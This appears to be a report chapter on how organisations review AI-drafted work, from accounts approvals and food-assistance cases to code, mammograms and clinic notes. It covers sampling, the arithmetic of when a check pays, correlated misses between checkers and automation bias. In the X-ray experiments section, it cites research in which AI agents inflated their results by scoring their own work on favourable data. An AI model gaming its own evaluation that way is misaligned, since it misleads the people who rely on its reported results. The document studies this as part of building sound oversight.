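Suppose an AI system drafts 2,000 payment approvals a week for an accounts department. A proper check takes 6 minutes, so checking every draft would take 12,000 minutes, but the reviewers have only 5,400. About 2% of the drafts are wrong, or 40 a week. These figures and the detection rates in the table are invented.

| How reviewers spend 5,400 minutes | Drafts read | Detection rate on those drafts | Errors caught | Errors that escape |
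|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush every draft, at 2.7 minutes each | 2,000 | 40% | 16 | 24 |
| Properly check 900 drafts chosen at random | 900 | 80% | about 14 | about 26 |
| Properly check the riskiest 900, if they hold 75% of the errors | 900 | 80% | 24 | 16 |

Rushing and random checking perform almost equally well, and which is better depends on how much accuracy reviewers lose when they hurry. The random 900 are 45% of the drafts, so checking them at a detection rate of 80% catches 36% of all errors. Rushing is better only if hurried reviewers catch more than that. The experiments on individual reviewers do not give this figure for written drafts, so a department would have to measure it, for instance by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many reviewers catch.

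Checking the riskiest drafts is better than rushing if those 900 contain more than half of the errors. A random 900 would contain 45% of them, so the ranking only has to be a little better than chance. An accounts department could probably do that by ranking new suppliers, changed bank details and amounts that match a recent payment highest. It should also consider how much each error would cost, since a wrong payment of €14,200 matters more than one of €14.

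### Why some checks should stay random

If reviewers read only the riskiest 900 drafts, the department cannot tell how many errors are in the other 1,100. In the example, those drafts contain 10 errors a week, but the department would not know if they contained 100. It would also miss any new kind of error that the ranking does not account for. Updating the ranking would not help much, because the department could learn only from errors in drafts already rated as risky.

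Moving a tenth of the checks to a random sample of the unread drafts lets few extra errors through. Suppose reviewers skip the 90 lowest-ranked of their 900 drafts and read a random 90 of the other 1,100 instead. If the ranking works at all, the skipped drafts contain at most 3 errors on average, of which reviewers would have caught 2.4. The random 90 contain 0.8 errors on average, and reviewers catch about 0.7, so the switch lets through at most about two more errors a week.

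One week's sample will usually contain one error or none, which is too few to conclude much from. After thirteen weeks, reviewers will have read 1,170 of these drafts and found eight or nine errors. That is enough to show that the unread drafts contain roughly 10 errors a week rather than 100, and to give the department some unbiased cases for improving its ranking.

### Risk scores and AI flags in food assistance

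A risk score helps reviewers choose which case to open but does not show them where in the case to look. An AI system that reads the file could point to a specific discrepancy, although it can find only errors that leave a trace in the documents. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated both approaches for SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. Under a 2025 law, states whose overpayments and underpayments reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the benefit costs from October 2027. Many states therefore want experienced staff to double-check cases before paying, but lack the staff to check every case thoroughly.

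The simulation used real errors found by state auditors, who investigate a random sample of households each month by re-interviewing recipients and collecting new information. Chohlas-Wood trained a risk model on the 2022 and 2023 audits and simulated reviews of the 2024 cases. Because the auditors had chosen households at random, the model could learn where errors occur across the whole caseload, which is another reason for an organisation to keep a random sample.

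The reviews were hypothetical. Chohlas-Wood assumed a reviewer takes 10 minutes to check one part of a case, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of correcting whatever is wrong there. The imagined AI system flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and 80% of its flags point to real errors. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes, and if the error is real, the reviewer has an 80% chance of correcting it. The AI never detects information that the applicant did not report, such as income from an undisclosed job.

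Twenty-seven jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) started at or above the 6% threshold. Reviewers who checked only AI flags brought 19 of them below it, and reviewers who followed only the risk scores brought 25 below it. Reviewers who checked the flags first and then made ordinary checks of unflagged cases, starting with the riskiest, brought 26 below it. In Massachusetts, reviewers working only from flags ran out of errors that the AI could detect while the state was still above the threshold. Ordinary review of the unflagged cases then brought the state below it.

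In the 25 jurisdictions where both approaches reached the target, review by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as the combined approach at the median. Much of this gap follows from the assumptions, under which a reviewer checking flags corrects 7.7 errors an hour, while one making ordinary checks corrects at most three parts of a case an hour, even if every part checked contains an error. The costs exclude building the AI system, and nobody has yet shown that a real system can flag these errors this reliably.

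The more robust result is that ordinary review is needed. When Chohlas-Wood varied the kinds of error the AI could detect, flags alone brought between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, while the combined approach brought down between 25 and 27. A state that doesn't know what its AI system misses is therefore safer if it keeps some ordinary review. The simulation may overstate how much that review finds, because it gives reviewers the same 50% chance of correcting every kind of error, including income that appears nowhere in the file. That seems generous unless they contact the household or consult other records.

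The District of Columbia missed the target under all three approaches. Combined review removed 55% of its error dollars, and it needed to remove 57%. One reason was that reviewers in the simulation checked only the flag on a flagged case, so they missed other errors in the same case. A department that uses AI flags could avoid this by including some flagged cases in its random sample and checking them in full.

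### When a check is worth its cost

Even a department with time to spare should not necessarily check everything. A check is worthwhile when the error rate multiplied by the cost of an undetected error exceeds the cost of checking. Since no check catches every error, a more exact version also multiplies that product by the fraction of errors the check catches.

In the accounts example, a proper check takes 6 minutes and catches 80% of errors. Among the riskiest 900 drafts, 3.3% are wrong, so checking them saves time overall if an escaped error takes more than 225 minutes to sort out. Only 0.9% of the other 1,100 are wrong, so checking those saves time only if an escaped error takes more than 825 minutes, or nearly 14 hours. If sorting out a wrong payment takes a full working day, the department should check the risky drafts and skip most of the others. It would still read the random sample,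 mainly for the information. To use the rule, somebody has to estimate how much harm an error does, which is easier for a duplicate invoice than for a missed cancer.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to an earlier experiment in which researchers gave consultants a task chosen because the AI model handled it badly. Consultants working without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but produced about 24 more wrong answers per hundred tasks. Using the AI was therefore worthwhile only if somebody could catch and correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

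In October 2026, Lijo tested how an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, applies the rule. It received one-page briefs containing nine financial figures, some with one deliberately inserted error, and could look up each figure in the companies' official filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours (600 minutes). Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the briefs contained an error.

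The reviewer largely followed this arithmetic when Lijo gave it the true error rate. At 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four briefs, and at 10% or more it checked every figure in every brief. It almost never checked only some of the figures, although even a single lookup caught about a third of the seeded errors.

The results were much worse when Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of briefs were wrong, although the true figure was 30%. It looked nothing up in 29 of 40 briefs and let wrong figures through in nine, compared with none when it knew the true rate. By the time estimates in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. Telling it to treat the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 briefs it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

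The reviewer looked up lines less often, but it did not become worse at recognising errors. Whenever a line it looked up exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. This was a small test of one model by one researcher, with the costs written into the instructions, and it provides no direct evidence about people. The arithmetic applies to anyone, though, and a manager who uses a supplier's accuracy claims to decide how much to check could make the same mistake.

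An organisation therefore needs its own estimate of the error rate before it stops checking. Lijo gives a rule of thumb based on standard statistics. If checking is no longer worthwhile below a certain error rate, dividing 3 by that rate gives roughly the number of drafts the organisation must check properly, without finding an error, to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. That is about 67 drafts for a rate of 4.5% and about 300 for 1%. It needs more if the checks miss errors. The drafts must also be of the same kind as the ones it wants to stop checking, so 300 error-free invoices from regular suppliers are weak evidence about invoices from new ones.

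### A company whose output outgrew its reviewers

The best evidence of what organisations do when V × L exceeds C comes from software. Programmers submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues usually review before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that in June 2025 set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year using AI tools. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

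The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then its labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
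| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Many of the extra approvals were probably quick, because reviewers had twice as many changes to read but commented on no more of them than before. Still, an approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

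Thorough review also remained slow. At the worst point, the slowest tenth of changes that received a commented human review took more than about 114 hours from first commit to completion. In 2026 that threshold was still around 73 hours, compared with about 63 before the surge. For all merged changes, whether or not a person had reviewed them, the threshold peaked near 66 hours and then fell in early 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company achieved this fall by routing work around human review. In terms of the accounts example, it stopped reading some of the drafts and probably rushed others. AI systems took over part of the work, and the section on second checks covers how far they can replace a human check.

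### What flat revert rates show

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly across the company. If less review had let many more serious errors through, one might expect that share to have risen. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. A revert happens only if an error gets through review, somebody notices it, and that person decides to undo the whole change instead of patching it. With fewer people reading the code, some errors may take longer to find, and a flaw that makes the software harder to maintain may never lead to a revert. The share can also stay flat while the damage grows. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all pull requests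 per developer rose 1.8 times, so the company was undoing more changes per developer, though they were a smaller share of the total.

The rise in bug fixes is harder to interpret. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. The developers may have been clearing old faults or repairing new ones written by AI, and He and colleagues could not tell which without the company's bug tracker. Flat reverts also don't show that human review had been unnecessary. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the company may not yet have discovered the faults it missed. To separate these possibilities, a study would have to trace individual faults to the changes that introduced them, and compare changes with and without human review.

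The company is also unusual because it placed no limits on spending for AI tools and had many new repositories, the separate collections of code in which developers work, so He and colleagues regard the productivity gain as an upper bound. Reviewers at companies with smaller gains would face less pressure.

### Why missing records don't prove missing reviews

Public projects on GitHub, a site where developers store code and review changes, seem to show even less human checking. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% were reviewed only by AI agents, and 15.9% had some human participation.

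In projects that received both AI-written and human-written changes, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the AI-written changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The earlier figures therefore do not mean that people neglect AI-written changes in particular. The projects and their reviewing habits explain much more of the difference than whether AI or a person wrote the change. However, about 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Counting such instructions as human review would overstate how closely people examined the code.

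The 61.4% is also an upper limit on the share that nobody reviewed. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed because they could not tell whether a maintainer had read it without commenting. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests received a human approval without a comment, and this method would have missed those approvals. An unrecorded review may still have caught errors, but nobody can later tell whether it took place, which matters when an organisation has to find out how an error was missed.

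Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked only at merged changes and followed them over time. In mid-2025, more than half of merged AI-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human-written ones. At the company, by contrast, human review became less common as AI use grew. A possible explanation, which neither study tests, is that open-source maintainers became more cautious about code from strangers, while the company's reviewers were checking colleagues' work under an output target.

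The trend also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of AI-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent for it, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent reader. Agarwal and colleagues report that AI-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she counts as an author checking her own work. An organisation that tracks its review rate should first decide how to classify that developer, and should count comments, silent approvals and instructions to agents separately.

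### Adding reviewers, reading less or receiving less

An organisation that cannot keep up can raise C, lower V, lower L, or accept that some work goes unread. Full review is the obvious choice where errors are severe or irreversible, but it is expensive. To review everything, the accounts department would need another 6,600 reviewer minutes a week, or about three more full-time reviewers. If they caught 80% of errors, they would still miss eight.

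Full review also limits how much time an AI system can save. Lijo uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. In that test, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI system's attempt. If an expert reviews every output, the work can go at most 3.7 times as fast, even with a model that answers instantly and is never wrong.

Hiring reviewers may not keep pace with demand. Naito shows that if the review load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, no matter how much spare capacity there was at first. At 30% annual growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years if capacity then stays constant. Slowing the load's growth helps more in the long run, and if the load stops growing, a department with enough reviewers today will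 still have enough later.

This is the case for limiting volume. In 2026 arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, began limiting each submitter to two submissions a month. Such a limit is simple to apply because nobody has to judge the work first, but it holds back good submissions along with bad ones. Naito's argument also concerns places where anyone can submit, such as patent offices, and depends on growth that may not last. In an accounts department, the number of invoices depends on how much the company buys. A limit of 900 AI drafts a week would let reviewers check them all, but somebody would still have to process the other 1,100 invoices. At the software company, however, the company's own target had encouraged the extra volume. He and colleagues suggest setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any output target.

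Risk tiers turn a ranking into a standing rule for how much of each kind of work to check. The accounts department might check every payment to a new bank account, one in five payments to new suppliers, and a random one in twenty of all other payments. A paper by He and colleagues recommends deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review and monitoring which code people no longer read. Otherwise reviewers make these decisions themselves when they are busy, and nobody knows which work went unread. Tiers need revision as the random sample turns up new kinds of error. If a tier depends on the payment amount, people may be tempted to split a large payment into smaller ones to avoid a check. Sampling without tiers is enough to estimate the error rate, but it leaves most errors in place.

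Submitters can also make their work quicker to check. If every draft approval arrived with the matching order and ledger entries, and this cut a proper check from 6 minutes to 2.7, the reviewers could check all 2,000 drafts in the time they already have. Eight errors would escape, half as many as when they check only the riskiest 900. Somebody would still have to gather the evidence. The reviewer also has to be able to trust it, so entries taken directly from the ledger are better than the AI system's description of them.

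Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 software practitioners in 31 countries how they deal with AI-written pull requests. Respondents were willing to review an AI-written change if its scope was limited, the submitter explained why the project needed it, and there was evidence beyond the standard automated tests that it worked. They also wanted the submitter to answer questions and somebody to take responsibility for the code after merging. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when these things are missing. These findings are based on what respondents said they would do, and they may act differently when many pull requests are waiting.

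Some projects already have such requirements. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose them, and 74% required human involvement. Strict requirements may discourage newcomers as well as careless submitters. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 294 projects, which estimated that AI-generated contributions had lowered the merge rate for one-time contributors' work by 18%, but did not show that the policies were responsible.

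In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a stricter version for companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors would select a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance, much as a student defends a thesis. If they could not, they would have to stop developing it until they had fixed the problem, and a unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release software. Sampling would take far less time than full review, and people who expected an audit might check their work more carefully. In a 1996 experiment the paper cites, people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. Nobody has tested the audits themselves, and they would not replace checks of the output, because a team can understand its work and still have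 made a mistake in it.

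## When a second check helps

An organisation that has chosen which work to check can also ask a second person or an AI system to check it again. The value of the second check depends on how many errors it catches that the first missed, which may be far fewer than the second checker's overall detection rate suggests.

### How much a second checker adds

Suppose one checker misses a share m₁ of the errors and another misses a share m₂. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a share m₁ × m₂, so two reviewers who each miss 20% let only 4% through. In practice, an error that fools one reviewer is often hard for the next one too. Errors that two workers or checkers tend to make on the same items are called correlated errors. If ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' misses, then

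joint miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂)).

This follows from marking each error 1 if a checker misses it and 0 if she catches it. The product of the two checkers' marks is 1 only when both miss the error, so the average product is the joint miss rate. That average equals the product of the checkers' average marks plus the covariance, which is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations. For marks of 0 and 1 with average m, the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)).

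The table applies the formula to the accounts department's 40 wrong drafts a week, with two reviewers who each miss 20%.

| Correlation (ρ) | Share both miss | Errors the second reviewer adds | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 8 |

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still often miss the same errors. Suppose a fifth of the wrong drafts are hard to catch, and each reviewer misses 80% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones. Each reviewer misses 20% of the wrong drafts overall, and both miss the same 13%, a correlation (ρ) of about 0.56. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as the ledger, might reduce this overlap, but keeping the reviewers apart would not.

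The department could estimate ρ by planting known errors and counting how many both reviewers miss. If it plants 100, it should expect both to miss about 4 if ρ is 0 and about 12 if ρ is 0.5.

Even an independent second check takes more time per error caught than a first one, because fewer errors remain. A first check catches one error every 225 minutes among the riskiest 900 drafts and one every 825 minutes among the other 1,100. A second check of the risky drafts catches only one more every 1,125 minutes. In this example, the department should check every draft once before checking any twice, unless the errors in the risky drafts are also much more harmful.

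### Two people watching an automated system

Airliners have two pilots, so the second might notice when the first relies too much on automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In simulated flights, they followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons at certain points on a map. An automated aid signalled when to act, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

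In *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), one- and two-person crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number.

If the partners' misses had been independent, pairs would have missed less than half as many events as students working alone. Testing 48 crews of each size should have been enough to detect a difference that large, but might have missed a smaller one. The co-pilots were not full-time checkers, because they also had to solve multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. In a parallel NASA simulation, pilots working in pairs made the same kinds of error, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

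Training helped more than adding a second person. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students who had ordinary training, but they did not miss fewer unannounced events. Telling students that they must verify each instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" beside it, had no significant effect. These results all concern a simple alarm system, and two people reading a language model's draft might do better or worse.

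### Letting an AI system assign the second reader

An organisation spends less time on second readings if it reserves them for the cases most likely to need them. MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, tested this approach. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The system also marked suspicious findings on the images.

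The trial supports using a risk score to assign second checks, but it is not evidence for leaving low-risk work unread, because a radiologist still read every examination.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the whole interval was below that limit, so the new method passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast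 cancer screening* presents the result as fewer missed cancers, 82 compared with 93, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, did rise significantly. Calculated from the detection rates in Sánchez's review and the interval cancer rates, it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) with AI support and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) without, so most of the rise comes from finding more cancers at screening. If some of these would never have caused harm, the figure overstates the benefit. However, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for cancers still confined to where they began, which makes it less likely that the extra cancers were mostly harmless.

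Reading fell by 44% in the trial, so if every reading counts equally, about one examination in eight still had a second reader. False alarms did not increase, since specificity was the same in both groups.

The trial tested the risk scores and the markings together, so its results do not show how much each contributed. Both came from the same system, so if it overlooks a cancer, it may give the examination a low score and also leave the cancer unmarked. A single radiologist then has to find the cancer without help. The interval cancer rate suggests that such cases did not outweigh the gains, at least with this system and these radiologists.

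### An AI system checking people

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the person does the work and the AI system checks it. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship, see patients on their own. A tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads their notes as they type and shows green for no concern, yellow for moderate concern and red for serious concern. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they don't have to change their decision.

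Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh when she listened to an infant's heart. She credits the tool and says she would have missed it on any other day. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied almost 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where a randomly chosen half of the clinicians had an AI decision support tool. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits from the written records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (one fewer per 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

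Penda had to do more than provide the software to get these gains. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in almost as large a share of visits as clinicians who could not see the alerts. Both rates were between 35% and 40%. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed each of them how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from zero, and 13% afterwards.

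The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first considered running it when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse.

In a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the interval from 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect. The researchers estimate that the true effect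 lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

Reviewers in this trial again gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians who had the tool. The two results are compatible because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure with or without the tool, so even a real reduction in errors could prevent only a few failures. The reviewers also judged care from the notes, and a tool that reads notes may improve clinicians' notes more than their care. The later trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, whereas the earlier one depended on coaching.

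The check is also only partly independent of the work, because AI Consult receives only what the clinician types. It can flag a missing temperature reading, but it cannot detect a heart murmur. If she records a symptom incorrectly, the tool's check relies on the same error.

### AI systems checking documents and code

AI checkers are cheap enough to run several times on the same work. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to help plant 100 errors in ten open-access psychology papers, then tested 11 systems and settings on them. Some errors were false statements, and others were deletions, such as removing the explanation of how researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about $0.30 per paper, and the worst caught 30. Pooling the output of every system raised the total to 93.

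Pooling different checkers helped because they found somewhat different errors, but seven errors still escaped all 11. If the checkers had missed errors independently at their individual rates, the chance of even one error escaping them all would have been only about 1.5%. They were all weak at spotting deletions, which accounted for all seven missed errors, including the removal of a statement about whether a study had reported all of its measures. Running the same model three times found nothing new.

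Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter more as an organisation adds checkers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors and made 512 comments. All 11 systems together made 3,641 comments, although many must have overlapped and some may have identified real flaws in the original papers. Someone has to read the comments to find the extra 22 errors. Litvak used an AI model to judge whether each comment matched a planted error, and checked only some of its judgements. The planted errors may not resemble the ones that AI systems or scientists make.

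Less is known about how well AI reviewers check code. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, nobody measured whether the AI reviewers caught the same faults as people. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) offers indirect evidence from AI-written changes to public projects. Developers merged 45% of the 281 changes that only AI agents had commented on, compared with 68% of the 1,176 that only people had.

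This doesn't show that the AI reviews were worse. A change may attract no human comments because nobody wants it, and rejecting a bad change is a success for review. Chowdhury and Ferdous also examined the 98 AI-reviewed changes that developers closed without merging. In 60% of these, fewer than a third of the comments were about a serious problem such as a crash, a security flaw or poor performance. The researchers identified such comments partly by keyword, so they may have missed useful ones worded differently. Neither measure gives the share of bugs caught, which an organisation would need to know before replacing a human reviewer with an AI one.

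The information a checker can see may matter as much as the model it uses. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agents inflated their results when they scored their own work, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data. The researchers then had a second agent score the results on data withheld from the first, and a third compare every claimed gain with the record of how the first agent had obtained it. The paper also cites work that found failures in AI-run research were hard to detect in the finished paper but much easier to detect with the full logs and code.

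### A scientist and a team of agents

Luthra and colleagues recorded who caught which errors in three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One scientist directed a team of AI agents that measured nanoparticle films with X-rays. One agent led the team, and others operated the equipment, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live plots. The sessions included more than 50 active hours. Afterwards, an AI system traced each correction through the messages to find who had made, caught and fixed the error.

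Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants. The lead agent made 45% to 61% of the errors, more than any other participant, and caught many of its own. In the first and third experiments, the scientist and the lead agent each caught about the same number of errors made by other participants. In the second, the lead agent's catches of other participants' errors made up 25% of all corrections, and the scientist's made up 8%.

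The scientist and the agents tended to catch different errors because they looked at different evidence. The agents worked from code, files and logs, and they caught two of the scientist's mistakes, a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. The scientist looked at the plots and noticed in one case that the measured points were still 0.05 mm apart, although the lead agent had confirmed that the equipment could move in steps as small as 0.01 mm. The setting was correct but the code did not apply it properly, so rereading the setting would not have revealed the problem.

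These are three experiments with one scientist at one facility. The audit could count only errors that somebody caught, so it can't show what share of all errors were caught, and there was no team without the scientist for comparison. The agents ran on Anthropic's software and an Anthropic model did most of the auditing, so the audit itself may contain correlated errors. To check the audit, Luthra and colleagues had a person and two OpenAI models review samples of the traced sequences. The person confirmed 62% to 86% of them, depending on the type and experiment, and the OpenAI models confirmed 79% to 94%. Most corrections still involved several participants when Luthra and colleagues counted only sequences that both OpenAI models had confirmed.

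### Who settles a disagreement

The joint-miss formula assumes that an error is caught as soon as either checker flags it. In practice, when the checkers disagree, someone has to decide who is right. Simple rules for settling disagreements have predictable drawbacks. Suppose each of two independent reviewers catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct drafts. If the department rejects a draft when either reviewer flags it, it catches 96% of errors but also rejects 19% of correct drafts. If it rejects a draft only when both reviewers flag it, it rejects just 1% of correct drafts but catches only 64% of errors, fewer than one reviewer would catch alone.

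A third person can do better than either rule, but her task is hard. Among 2,000 drafts with 40 errors, the two reviewers disagree on about 366, and only about 13 of these contain an error. She therefore faces the low-prevalence problem, in which people miss targets because they are rare. If she wrongly clears half of those 13, about eight errors go uncaught in total, the same number as with a single reviewer, although the second check might still have reduced false alarms.

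At Penda, the clinician whose work the tool has flagged also decides whether to follow its advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 92% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases.

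That result counts against leaving the decision to the person under review, but it doesn't mean that clinicians should always obey the tool. The experts worked from records, while the clinician had seen the patient and knew which tests the clinic could do. Some of the tool's advice was also unsafe, and a clinician who always complied would have followed it. Penda could have a senior colleague review a sample of the red alerts that clinicians reject, to see whether the clinicians or the alerts are more often wrong.

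Changes can also be left undecided when no reviewer is responsible for the decision. The AI reviewers that Chowdhury and Ferdous studied commented on changes but never approved or rejected one on their own. About 20% of the changes reviewed only by AI were still open when the data were collected, compared with 10% of those reviewed only by people. Some of the changes reviewed only by AI may have been waiting for a person with the authority to decide.

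Where possible, evidence from outside both checkers should settle their disagreement. In the X-ray experiments, the scientist gave the agents a distance between the sample and the detector, and the analysis agent disputed it. Calibration data from a standard material showed that the scientist's figure was inaccurate. When the accounts department's reviewers disagree about a possible duplicate, the department can ask the supplier whether it sent one order or two.

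### When checkers rely on each other

A second check can make the first one worse. A manager who knows that an AI system will screen her approvals may read them less carefully, while the people who run the system assume that she reads everything. If each checker's miss rate rises from 20% to 40% and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, 28% of errors get past both, compared with 20% for one careful reviewer.

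People tend to make less effort in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which groups of three watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Automation can have a similar effect. In one of Skitka's experiments, students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors.

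Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events compared with 84 for those without it, because the aid announced most events correctly. An organisation that looks only at the total could therefore miss how much less vigilant its people have become until the system fails on something important. Planting errors that the AI system is known to miss would reveal the decline earlier.

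Checkers don't always come to rely on each other. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who could not. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid the errors before the tool pointed them out. The study lasted less than three months, so it can't show whether the habit would last for years or continue without the tool. Most clinicians also left fewer red alerts unresolved as the study went on, but those who had ignored the most alerts began to ignore more of them towards the end.

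## Who answers for an AI system's mistake

Some errors will get past all of an organisation's checks, and the organisation then has to decide who answers for the result. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a case at a US consumer electronics company, where a marketing employee used an AI system to set and post product prices. Because of a mistake in the instructions, the system listed a flagship device at 85% off for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered one. The faulty instructions are most obviously to blame, but someone had also allowed the system to post prices without approval, and perhaps nobody had the job of checking them.

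### Four roles

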